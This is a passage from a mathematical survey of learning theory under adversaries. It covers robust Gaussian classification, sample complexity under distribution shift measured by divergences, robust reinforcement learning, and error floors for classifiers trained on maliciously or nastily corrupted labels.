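where $z$ ranges over the allowed perturbations. The best robust classifier, which knows $\theta$, has an error of $1-\Phi(s/2)$.

Their example shows that two problems with the same clean error can have very different values of $s$. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to $6/\sqrt d$. In the first problem, every coordinate of $\theta$ equals $6/\sqrt d$. In the second, the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. Both vectors have length 6, so without an adversary the best classifier errs on about one in a billion inputs in either problem. In the first problem, the adversary can cancel every coordinate, which gives $s=0$ and a robust error of one half. In the second, with $d=10{,}000$, the adversary can reduce the first coordinate only from 6 to 5.94, and the best robust error is 1.4 in a billion.

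For problems with a given $s$ above zero, the minimax excess risk is of order

$$e^{-s^2/8}\,\frac dn,$$

up to factors that matter less than the exponential when $s$ is large. No floor appears, because the excess risk leaves out the error $1-\Phi(s/2)$ that even the best robust classifier has.

The lower bound follows from a known one for classification with clean inputs. An adversary who shifts the two classes by $-z$ and $+z$ turns the problem into a clean one with means $\pm(\theta-z)$. Each classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error in this shifted problem, and the two are equal for the best robust classifier. So a classifier's robust excess risk is at least its ordinary excess risk in the shifted problem. Dan and colleagues also show that every clean problem with signal-to-noise ratio $s$ arises in this way from some problem with an adversary, so the clean lower bound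 applies to robust excess risk too.

The upper bound uses an algorithm that estimates the mean and the covariance, computes the adversary's best $z$ for those estimates, and builds the classifier for the shifted means. The averaged template of Schmidt and colleagues skips the computation of $z$. With unlimited data, it converges to the best classifier for clean inputs, which gives weight to coordinates that the adversary can cancel, so its excess risk generally levels off above zero.

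The formula for the best robust error also gives a stronger lower bound for the earlier example with $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6.5$ and $r=0.25$. The explicit lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues is less than one example there, so it rules nothing out. Its proof requires the adversary to cancel $\mu$ completely. If the adversary instead cancels as much of each coordinate as it can, every method has a robust error of at least about 34% after one example, averaged over the prior. Reaching 1% takes at least five examples, so simple averaging, which needed six, is close to the best possible.

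The two papers cover different sample sizes. Schmidt and colleagues analyze learning from the first few examples, when the learner has only a rough idea of $\theta$. The rate of Dan and colleagues applies once $n$ is much larger than $d$ and the estimated mean is accurate. In that range, the adversary multiplies the complexity term by about $e^{r\|\theta\|-r^2/2}$, which stays bounded while $r$ is at most of order $1/\|\theta\|$ and grows exponentially beyond that. For example, if $\theta$ has length 3 and the adversary may move each input by a Euclidean distance of 1, then $s$ falls from 6 to 4 and the factor $e^{-s^2/8}$ rises from 0.011 to 0.135. The learner then needs about 12 times as much data for the same excess risk.

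## Shifted test distributions: robustness as a multiplier on sample size

A test-time adversary can also change how often each kind of input appears without altering the inputs themselves, as in the earlier example of a classifier trained at one hospital and used at another. The learner has only clean data from the first hospital, but must find a classifier that does well on every mix of patients within a shift budget $\rho$.

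### Risk over a ball of distributions

To describe a shift from $P$ to $Q$, give each case a weight $L$, the ratio of its frequency under $Q$ to its frequency under $P$. The weights average to 1 under $P$. The Cressie–Read divergence of order $k>1$ measures how uneven they are:

$$D_k(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac{\mathbb E_P[L^k]-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

For $k=2$ this is half the variance of the weights, or half the $\chi^2$ divergence. As $k$ approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence. The robust risk of a classifier is its highest error rate over all $Q$ with $D_k(Q\|P)\le\rho$. When $k$ is small, large weights add less to the divergence, so the adversary can make rare cases much more common. The results below depend on $k$ through $k^*=k/(k-1)$, which equals 3 at $k=1.5$, 2 at $k=2$ and 1.5 at $k=3$.

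With $k=2$ and $\rho=1$, a group that makes up a third of the first hospital's patients could make up all of the second hospital's, or a group could grow from 1% to 15% of patients. With $\rho=0.01$, the 1% group could grow only to 2.4%.

### Why there is no floor in the excess risk

The adversary wants to make a classifier's mistakes as common as possible. Giving different weights to different mistakes would use up budget without raising the error rate further, so the best strategy gives all mistakes one weight and all correct cases another. The robust risk therefore depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error $p$. For $k=2$, Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the exact formula

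$$I(p)=p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

which holds until $I(p)$ reaches 1 at $p=1/(1+2\rho)$. The table gives values for $\rho=1$. The last column shows how much the robust risk changes per unit of change in the ordinary error.

| Ordinary error | Robust risk | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 72 |
| 0.001 | 0.046 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.9 |

The function is continuous and increasing, so a learner whose ordinary error approaches the best in the class also approaches the best robust risk. The excess risk therefore goes to zero as the amount of clean data grows. This setting has no error floor like the one under contaminated training data, where the learner cannot tell the possible true distributions apart.

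The total robust risk can still be high, even with unlimited data. If the best classifier in the class errs on 1% of the training population, its robust risk is 15%, which the excess risk does not include. If every classifier in the class errs on at least a third of the population, each has a robust risk of 1, so the excess risk is trivially zero.

Because $I$ is increasing, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest robust risk. The learner is looking for the same classifier as before, but has to approximate it more closely.

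### How many more examples

In August 2026, Aigner-Horev and colleagues determined the sample complexity for every fixed $k>1$. Let $d$ again be the VC dimension, and let $\delta$ be the allowed failure probability. If some classifier in the class is perfect on the training population, the learner needs

$$n\ \asymp\ \max\left\{\frac1\alpha,\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\alpha^{k^*}}\right\}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

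examples, with constants that depend on $k$. The theorem covers every class with finite VC dimension and at least three classifiers, for small enough $\alpha$ and $\delta$.

The exponent comes from the steepness of $I$ near zero. Raising the probability of a rare event from $p$ to $q$ takes weights of $q/p$, which contribute $p(q/p)^k=q^k/p^{k-1}$ to the average of $L^k$. The budget limits this to about $k(k-1)\rho$, so for small $p$

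$$I(p)\ \asymp\ \rho^{1/k}\,p^{1-1/k}.$$

Setting this to $\alpha$ and solving for $p$ shows that the learner must reach an ordinary error of order $\alpha^{k^*}/\rho^{1/(k-1)}$. Assouad's method showed that ordinary learning takes about $d/p$ examples when the class contains a perfect classifier, and substituting $p$ gives the second term of the maximum.

The lower bound follows from the ordinary lower bound, because a learner with robust risk at most $\alpha$ has ordinary error at most $p$. Any good ordinary learner achieves the upper bound. Choosing a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample achieves it up to a logarithmic factor, and a known method based on majority votes removes that factor.

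For $k=2$, $\rho=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the factor in front of $d+\log(1/\delta)$ rises from 100 to 10,000. Under the exact formula for $I$, the required ordinary error is 0.0000495, about 200 times smaller than 0.01, so the theorem's value of 10,000 is correct to within a factor of about two. With $d=100$, the explicit sample-size bound for expected error, from Assouad's method, rises from 1,820 to 368,000 examples.

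We can also write the result as a bound on the robust risk:

$$\frac dn+\rho^{1/k}\Big(\frac dn\Big)^{1-1/k}.$$

The second term, the robustness term, contains the budget multiplied by a power of $d/n$, so it shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the complexity term. With $k=2$, $\rho=1$ and $d=100$, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million examples reduces the complexity term from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the robustness term from 0.1 to 0.01. When the budget is small enough that $\rho\le\alpha$, robustness changes the required sample size by at most a constant factor.

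### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, the corresponding sample complexity is

$$\max\left\{\frac1{\alpha^2},\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\alpha^{\max(k^*,2)}}\right\}\Big(d+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the two settings at $\rho=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Factor if some classifier is perfect | Factor if none need be |
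|---|---|---|
| No shift | 100 | 10,000 |
| $k=3$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $k=2$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $k=1.5$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At $k=2$, robustness multiplies the required sample size by 100 if a perfect classifier exists and only by a constant factor otherwise. This is because small error rates are easier to estimate precisely. From $n$ examples, a learner can determine an ordinary error of $p$ to within about $\sqrt{pd/n}$, provided $p$ is above $d/n$. For small $p$, the slope of $I$ is of order $1+\sqrt{\rho/p}$. Multiplying the estimation error by this slope gives at most about $\sqrt{d/n}+\sqrt{\rho d/n}$. The $p$ cancels in the second term, so the gain in precision near zero exactly offsets the steeper slope.

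For $k<2$, the slope grows faster than the precision improves, so the smallest error rates determine the sample size. For $k>2$ and a large budget, error rates near the point where $I$ reaches 1 determine how the sample size depends on the budget.

For $k=2$, earlier bounds by Zhou and Liu placed the sample complexity between $d/\alpha$ and $d/\alpha^2$ when a perfect classifier exists, and between $d/\alpha^2$ and $d/\alpha^4$ when none does (the agnostic case). For a fixed budget, it is of order $d/\alpha^2$ in both cases. At $\alpha=0.01$, this lowers the upper bound for the agnostic case by a factor of 10,000.

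### Rare events in other losses

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, had already found the agnostic exponent for general bounded losses. Their method picks the model with the lowest robust risk on the sample. Its excess risk is of order

$$n^{-1/\max(k^*,2)}$$

up to logarithms, and they prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $n$. At $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the excess risk takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. They leave the best dependence on the dimension open, and their upper bound uses a measure of complexity that can be infinite for a class with finite VC dimension. Aigner-Horev and colleagues settle both points for classification error.

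The slower rate comes from large, rare losses. For a model with loss $\ell$, Duchi and Namkoong rewrite the robust risk as

$$\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k^*}\big]\Big)^{1/k^*}\right\}.$$

Only losses above the level $\eta$ count, and the power $k^*$ gives the largest ones the most influence. At $k=1.5$ the learner has to estimate a third moment, which can depend almost entirely on cases missing from the sample.

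The lower bound uses Le Cam's two-point method with a loss that is usually zero. Li (2026) gives a short version in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences*:

1. Under $P_0$ the loss is always 0. The adversary cannot add cases that never occur, so the robust risk is 0.
2. Under $P_1$ the loss is 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The adversary can raise that probability to $\alpha=I(p)$, so the robust risk is $\alpha$.
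3. A sample of $n$ observations from $P_1$ contains only zeros with probability $(1-p)^n\ge1-np$. If $n\le1/(2p)$, this is at least one half, and every estimate of the robust risk misses by at least $\alpha/2$ with probability at least $1/4$ under one of the two distributions.

For $k=2$, $\rho=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this means that no method can reliably estimate to within 0.005 from 10,000 observations. Without an adversary, the two distributions would be nearly interchangeable, because their average losses differ by only 0.00005.

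The argument uses a rarer event for each larger sample. For a fixed distribution that meets certain smoothness conditions, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error of the fitted parameters eventually shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The slow rate is therefore a worst-case guarantee, and the error will be smaller on many data sets.

With a general loss, robust training can also change which model is best. Duchi and Namkoong used a logistic loss to train digit classifiers on mostly handwritten digits, with a small share of typed ones. Robust training lowered the error on typed digits by one to two percentage points, and by up to nine points on the digit 9. It raised the error on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 points.

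### What decides the price

Li's April 2026 paper extends the analysis to other divergences. Suppose the divergence is the average of $\phi(L)$ for some convex function $\phi$. Raising an event from probability $p$ to $q$ requires a weight $x=q/p$ and adds about $p\,\phi(x)=q\,\phi(x)/x$ to the divergence. If the divergence is limited to $\rho$, the adversary can only use weights for which $\phi(x)/x$ is at most about $\rho/q$. How fast $\phi(x)/x$ grows therefore determines how rare an event the adversary can raise to probability $q$.

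- **Cressie–Read with $k>1$.** The ratio grows like $x^{k-1}$. To raise an event to probability $\alpha$, the adversary can use weights of order $(\rho/\alpha)^{1/(k-1)}$, and $1/p=x/\alpha$ is then the factor $\rho^{1/(k-1)}/\alpha^{k^*}$ from the classification theorem.
- **KL divergence.** The ratio grows only like $\log x$, so the weights can be of order $e^{\rho/\alpha}$ and the sample size is exponential in $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.01$, $1/p$ is about 40,000 for a budget of 0.05, about 6 million for 0.1, and more than $10^{45}$ for 1.
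- **Total variation and Hellinger distance.** The ratio levels off, so the adversary can raise an event to a fixed probability however rare it was. No sample size is then enough for every distribution.

Li also proves upper bounds for sample average approximation, which computes the robust risk using the sample in place of the unknown distribution. For losses between 0 and 1 and Cressie–Read divergences with $k>1$, it needs $\alpha^{-\max(k^*,2)}$ observations up to logarithmic factors, which is optimal. For KL divergence, the upper bound is also exponential.

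These bounds concern estimating the robust risk of one fixed loss. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave open the rates for learning a classifier under KL divergence. But if a perfect classifier exists, their reduction to ordinary learning works for KL divergence without change, so learning also requires exponentially many samples in that case.

### When robust learning needs fewer samples

Robustness does not always require extra data. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For each state and action, a simulator draws examples of the next state. After training, an adversary may change the next-state distribution of each state-action pair separately, within a budget $\rho$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and $\gamma<1$ is again the discount factor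 for future rewards. The agent must find a strategy whose worst-case total reward is within $\alpha$ of the best possible from every starting state.

Without an adversary, this takes about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\alpha^2)$ samples. If total variation distance measures the shift, the optimal number for small enough $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max(1-\gamma,\rho)\,\alpha^2}$$

up to logarithms. This is never more than in the ordinary problem, and it is smaller by a factor of $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ once $\rho$ exceeds $1-\gamma$. Earlier upper and lower bounds were too far apart to show whether robust learning was harder or easier.

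The saving comes from the adversary's power to send the agent to the worst state. From any state, it can do so with probability $\rho$ at each step. The advantage of a good starting state therefore lasts only about $1/\rho$ steps. If $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the robust values of the best and worst states, then

$$V_{\max}\le1+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)V_{\max}+\rho V_{\min}\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_{\max}-V_{\min}\le\frac1{1-\gamma(1-\rho)}.$$

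For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$, the values differ by at most 9.2, compared with up to 100 without an adversary, so mistakes about where an action leads matter less.

This comparison keeps $\alpha$ fixed in units of reward. An error of 1 is 1% of a range of 100 but more than 10% of a range of 9.2. If we ask for the same accuracy relative to each problem's largest possible range, the robust problem in this example takes about ten times as many samples instead of a tenth as many.

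With the $\chi^2$ divergence, robust learning needs more samples than ordinary learning even for a fixed $\alpha$. Shi and colleagues prove that when $\rho$ is of order 1, the required number is of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2)$, which exceeds the ordinary requirement by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. They define the divergence without the factor of one half, so a budget of 1 here corresponds to $\rho=1/2$ in the classification results.

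For other budgets their upper and lower bounds left gaps, which Chen and colleagues narrow in their 2026 monograph on reinforcement learning. Their upper bounds, up to constants and logarithms, are

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\alpha^2}\ \text{ for }\rho\lesssim(1-\gamma)^2,\qquad \frac{SA\sqrt\rho}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2}\ \text{ for }(1-\gamma)^2\lesssim\rho\lesssim1,\qquad \frac{SA\,\rho}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2}\ \text{ for }\rho\gtrsim1.$$

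The bounds for small and large budgets are optimal, and the bound for intermediate budgets is too large by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The paper concludes that $\chi^2$ robustness never reduces the number of samples needed.

The table shows the samples per state and action for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ordinary problem takes 1,000,000 samples. Each column is comparable with this baseline but not with the other column, because the two divergences measure shift on different scales.

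| Budget $\rho$ | Total variation | $\chi^2$ divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | between 1 and 10 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | between 3 and 32 million |
| 1 | not covered | 100 million |

The choice of divergence for the adversary's budget matters here for the same reason as in classification. Under total variation, the adversary can raise the probability of a bad next state from $p$ to $p+\rho$, so an error in estimating $p$ causes an equal error in the worst-case probability. Under the $\chi^2$ divergence, the adversary can raise the probability to $p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$, which is steep near $p=0$ and so magnifies errors in estimating the probability of rare outcomes.

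These rates assume a simulator that produces the same number of samples for every state-action pair. For a fixed data set, Shi and colleagues replace $SA$ with one over the frequency of the rarest pair, a number that can be much larger. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives optimal rates under total variation for agents judged by their long-run average reward. When the tolerated error is small, the sample complexity in that setting has an additional term that depends on the budget.

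Total variation reduces the number of samples needed in Shi and colleagues' setting, yet Li proves that it can require arbitrarily many. The results differ because Li's adversary may use only outcomes that can occur in training, so the learner must find out whether a rare bad outcome is possible. Shi and colleagues let the adversary send the agent to any state, so the threat exists whatever the simulator shows. Similarly, in classification, if a total variation adversary may invent new cases, every classifier's robust risk is its ordinary error plus $\rho$, capped at 1. The $\rho$ cancels in the excess risk, so this stronger adversary does not increase the number of examples the learner needs.

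## Corrupted examples in classification: the floor depends on what the learner may output

Classifiers trained on corrupted data also face an error floor. Researchers took nearly forty years to find its exact value because it depends on whether the learner must output one label per input or may output probabilities.

Suppose that some classifier in the class labels every clean example correctly. Three kinds of adversary then differ in what they may change:

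- Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, is Huber contamination of inputs and labels, except that the adversary may choose each bad example in light of the earlier ones.
- Nasty noise is strong contamination, so the adversary also chooses which examples to replace.
- Under agnostic noise, the inputs stay clean. The adversary fixes in advance a rule that changes the labels of at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the population.

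Below, error means the share of clean labels that the learner gets wrong. If we instead counted disagreements with the corrupted labels, as in the agnostic setting of the section on Assouad's method, choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes would achieve the best possible error under agnostic noise, about $\varepsilon$.

### One point with both labels

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the first lower bound using what they call the method of induced distributions. In their version, the learner has separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a simpler proof with a single source.

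Take two classifiers that agree on an input $u$ and disagree on an input $v$. The clean population contains only these two inputs, and $v$ has probability $\alpha$, the target accuracy. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it returns $v$ with the wrong label. The learner then sees:

| Example | Probability |
|---|---|
| $u$ with its label | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$ |
| $v$ with the true label | $(1-\varepsilon)\alpha$ |
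| $v$ with the wrong label | $\varepsilon$ |

The last two probabilities are equal when

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

At this noise rate, $v$ appears with both labels equally often, whichever classifier is right. The data are the same in both cases, so a learner that picks one label for $v$ mislabels it in one of them and has an error of $\alpha$ there, however large the sample. At higher noise rates, the adversary can use its extra turns to supply clean examples.

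For a target error of 10%, the limit is $1/11$, or 9.1% noise. A Huber adversary needed the same share to hide the difference between a fair coin and a 60% coin, since the proof is a case of the matching construction for corrupted data. Solving for $\alpha$ turns the limit into an error floor of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. This floor applies when nothing is assumed about the inputs. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) avoids it for linear classifiers by restricting the inputs' distribution and margin.

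The adversary's strength here lies in piling its examples onto one input. Diochnos contrasts this with random classification noise, which flips each label independently with probability $\varepsilon<1/2$. A classifier with true error $p$ then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

so the best classifier still has the fewest expected disagreements. The noise only multiplies the number of examples in the upper bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10% noise and 25 at 40%. An adversary who chooses whether to flip each label, but only at randomly selected examples, doesn't make the problem harder than this.

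### How many examples it takes just below the limit

Let the noise rate be $\varepsilon=\alpha/(1+\alpha)-\Delta$ for a small $\Delta>0$. Learning to accuracy $\alpha$ is now possible, and Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, show that it takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\Delta^2}+\frac d\Delta$$

examples, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension.

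The first term comes from the heavy point $v$. Its true label now appears slightly more often than the wrong one, by $(1+\alpha)\Delta$ per example, which gives a lead of about $n\Delta$ over $n$ examples. Both labels have a frequency of about $\alpha$, so chance alone moves the lead by about $\sqrt{\alpha n}$. The true label can be distinguished from the wrong one only once $n$ is above the order of $\alpha/\Delta^2$.

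For the second term, the adversary can use a slightly lighter point, with probability $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and balance its labels exactly. A learner that guesses wrong there is allowed only an error of order $\Delta$ on the other inputs. If the population also contains about $d$ rare points with a total probability of a few times $\Delta$, then by the rare-points argument from Assouad's method, the learner needs on the order of $d/\Delta$ examples to label enough of them correctly.

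The term that grows fastest near the limit therefore does not depend on the dimension. The other term, $d/\Delta$, is the ordinary complexity requirement $d/\alpha$ with $\Delta$ in place of $\alpha$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give efficient algorithms that come close to the bound for two classes, including unions of at most $d$ intervals on a line. They also show that choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes needs about $d\alpha/\Delta^2$ examples. The table uses $\alpha=0.1$ and $d=100$ and ignores constants and logarithms.

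| Noise rate $\varepsilon$ | $\Delta$ | $\alpha/\Delta^2$ | $d/\Delta$ | Needed for fewest mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0809 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0899 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.0908 | 0.0001 | 10 million | 1 million | 1 billion |

Without noise, $d/\alpha$ is 1,000. At 8.1% noise, the sample size depends mostly on the number of labels to learn, but at 9.08%, deciding the label of a single input takes most of the data.

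### Tossing a coin at the heavy point

For learners that output a fixed classifier, the floor under nasty and agnostic noise is $2\varepsilon$. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved this for nasty noise in 2002, again with one heavy point. Let $v$ have probability $2\varepsilon$. The adversary uses its budget of $\varepsilon$ to flip the label on half of the appearances of $v$, so the labels of $v$ become fair coin tosses. With enough data, choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample attains this floor. The true classifier disagrees with at most a share $\varepsilon$ of that sample, so the chosen one does too. The chosen classifier therefore disagrees with at most $2\varepsilon$ of the clean sample.

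If the learner instead tosses a coin each time it has to label $v$, it mislabels $v$ half the time, whichever label is true. The error falls from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ in this example, and from $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ to half that in the example with malicious noise.

Kearns and Li wrote that all their results also hold for classifiers that toss coins. For their main limit, this is wrong. The proof relies on the fact that any disagreement with the truth at $v$ costs the full $\alpha$, and a coin toss costs only $\alpha/2$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that for randomized predictions the limit on the noise rate is

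$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

instead, which for a target of 10% means 16.7% noise rather than 9.1%. The adversary can still make the two cases look identical. But a lower bound binds only the learners it quantifies over, and this one covers only those that must commit to a label.

Part of the difference comes from the success criterion. Suppose the learner tosses the coin once, during training, and then always gives $v$ the same label. Its expected error is also $\alpha/2$, so it does just as well under minimax risk, which averages over the learner's own randomness. But its error is $\alpha$ with probability $1/2$, so it doesn't meet Kearns and Li's criterion, which requires a small error with high probability.

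The floor of $2\varepsilon$ for fixed classifiers also depends on the heavy point. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, points out that if no single input has much probability, a learner can toss a separate coin for every input in advance and keep the results. The tosses average out over the inputs, so the resulting fixed classifier has nearly the same error as the randomized one. The higher floor for fixed classifiers therefore matters little for photographs, where the same image hardly ever appears twice.

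### One prediction that is safe against every classifier

A coin toss solves the problem with two classifiers, but a real class has many, and the learner doesn't know which points the adversary has tampered with. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could attain the halved floor only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs. With a sample proportional to $d$, they reached $\frac67$ of the old floor, and they asked whether one could do better. Blanc answered the question in April 2026 with a learner that comes within any $\kappa>0$ of

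$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

using on the order of $d/\kappa^2$ examples.

The method looks for a randomized prediction $h$ that would be accurate enough whichever classifier turned out to be the truth. For each classifier $c$ in the class, it requires

$$\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=y_i}\mathbb P\big(h(x_i)\ne y_i\big)\ \le\ \frac12\,\#\{i:\ c(x_i)\ne y_i\}.$$

The left side is the expected number of errors on the examples that fit $c$, and the right side is half the number of examples that don't. If $c$ is the truth, every clean example fits it and only the adversary's examples can fail to, so the right side is at most $\varepsilon n/2$. Dividing by the number of clean examples, $(1-\varepsilon)n$, shows that the expected error rate of $h$ on them is at most $\frac12\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$.

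We can use von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that a single $h$ satisfies all these conditions at once, because each condition is linear in the probabilities that $h$ assigns. By the theorem, such an $h$ exists if, for every weighting of the classifiers, some $h$ satisfies the weighted average of the conditions. This is much easier to show, because $h$ may depend on the weights and we can check one example at a time.

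Suppose classifiers with 60% of the weight predict $+1$ at an input.

1. If the example's label is $+1$, then 60% of the weight fits it and 40% doesn't. The condition is $0.6\,\mathbb P(h=-1)\le\frac12\cdot0.4$, so $h$ must predict $+1$ with probability at least $2/3$.
2. If the label is $-1$, the condition is $0.4\,\mathbb P(h=+1)\le\frac12\cdot0.6$, so that probability may be at most $3/4$.

Any probability between $2/3$ and $3/4$ satisfies both. In general, if the weights favour $+1$ by odds of $s$ to 1, the probability must lie between $1-\frac1{2s}$ and $\frac s2$. This range is never empty, because $s+\frac1s\ge2$ for every positive $s$. At even odds it contains only $1/2$, the coin toss. With a factor smaller than $\frac12$ in the conditions, no prediction would work at even odds, so $\frac12$ is the smallest possible factor.

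An arbitrary $h$ could fit the sample and still fail on new inputs, so Blanc also has to keep $h$ simple. The learner draws seven classifiers according to the weights, then uses their majority vote with probability $16/19$ and a single one of them otherwise. In the example above, this predicts $+1$ with probability 0.69, which is within the range, whereas using one randomly drawn classifier would give only 0.6. Majority votes of seven classifiers have a VC dimension of order $d$, so the sample size grows only in proportion to $d$. To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adds weight to the classifier whose condition $h$ violates most. This takes on the order of $1/\kappa$ rounds.

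### The dimension and the noise now multiply

Near their own limit, randomized learners need more data than fixed classifiers do near theirs. For noise rates $\Delta$ below $2\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\frac{d\,\alpha}{\Delta^2},$$

and the detailed form of Blanc's theorem matches it up to a logarithmic factor. With $\alpha=0.1$, $d=100$ and $\Delta=0.001$, this is 10 million examples. The two terms for fixed classifiers added up to 200,000 at the same distance from their limit.

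A rough calculation explains the product. If the learner must choose fixed labels, an adversary gains nothing by balancing the labels of many points instead of one, because a learner that guesses at many points gets about half of them right. Against a learner that tosses coins, the adversary loses nothing by spreading the noise over $d$ points, and it gains an advantage because some of the points appear less often among the clean examples than they should, so their labels take less noise to balance. With about $n\alpha/d$ clean appearances per point, the relative saving in noise is of order $\sqrt{d/(n\alpha)}$. This raises the error by about $\alpha$ times this fraction, or $\sqrt{\alpha d/n}$, which drops below $\Delta$ only when $n$ exceeds the order of $d\alpha/\Delta^2$.

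At 9.08% noise and a target error of 10%, a learner that must output a fixed classifier needs on the order of 11 million examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' randomized learner tolerates noise slightly above 9.1% with a sample of order $d/\alpha$, which is 1,000 here and the same order as without noise. Allowing probabilities therefore removes nearly all of the extra examples that robustness requires at this noise rate.

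### Why nasty noise costs more

Bshouty and colleagues showed that no learner, randomized or not, can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ under nasty noise. Blanc proves that the true floor is $\frac32\varepsilon$, halfway between this bound and the $2\varepsilon$ floor for fixed classifiers.

The learner for malicious noise attains this bound. It makes at most $\varepsilon n/2$ errors in expectation on the clean examples that remain, and it may misclassify all $\varepsilon n$ clean examples that the adversary replaced. Its expected number of errors on the original sample is therefore at most $\frac32\varepsilon n$.

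In the lower bound, each of the adversary's replacements serves two purposes. The construction uses $d$ points that the class can label in every possible way. Two of them have a clean probability of about $\varepsilon$ each, and the others share the remaining probability equally.

- The adversary removes almost all examples of the first heavy point. The few that remain have the wrong label, and the point now appears as often as each of the light ones.
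- It replaces the removed examples with copies of the second heavy point, carrying the wrong label. That point then shows both labels equally often.

At the second point, the learner can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an error of $\varepsilon/2$. It can't tell which of the remaining points is the first one, and nearly all of them have correct labels, so it does best to predict the labels it sees. This adds the full $\varepsilon$ of error at the first point. The total is $\frac32\varepsilon$, minus an amount of order $1/d$, for noise rates up to about one third. With $d=100$ and 10% noise, the exact expression gives a floor of 14.6%, which more data does not lower.

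The first part of this attack works only because the learner doesn't know how often each input should appear. A learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs can detect that a common input has almost vanished, and Blanc proves that the floor then falls to $\varepsilon$. For each classifier $c$, the learner calculates how many examples the adversary must have changed if $c$ is the truth, counting both labels that contradict $c$ and inputs that appear too often. The minimax theorem again gives one prediction whose error against every $c$ is at most the fraction of examples changed under that $c$. Instead of knowing the distribution, the learner can use on the order of $d/\kappa^4$ clean unlabelled inputs, up to logarithmic factors. These inputs lower the floor itself, which no number of additional corrupted examples could do, whereas in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem unlabelled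 inputs could replace most of the labelled ones.

| Adversary | Fixed classifier | Randomized prediction | At $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | $\frac12\,\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 11.1% and 5.6% |
| Nasty, unknown inputs | $2\varepsilon$ | $\frac32\varepsilon$ | 20% and 15% |
| Nasty, known input distribution | $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 20% and 10% |
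| Agnostic | $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | 20% and 10% |

For fixed classifiers, choosing the one with the fewest mistakes attains every floor in the table. For randomized learners, Blanc shows that no single algorithm attains the optimum for both malicious and agnostic noise, even with unlimited data and a class of VC dimension 1. Choosing an optimal algorithm therefore requires knowing what kind of corruption to expect, although the one designed for malicious noise has a better guarantee than any fixed classifier under all three kinds.

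### From malicious to nasty noise

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two adversaries for learners that must run in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm handles malicious noise with error $\tau$ on every input distribution, they convert it into an efficient one for nasty noise with an error of about

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tau+\varepsilon.$$

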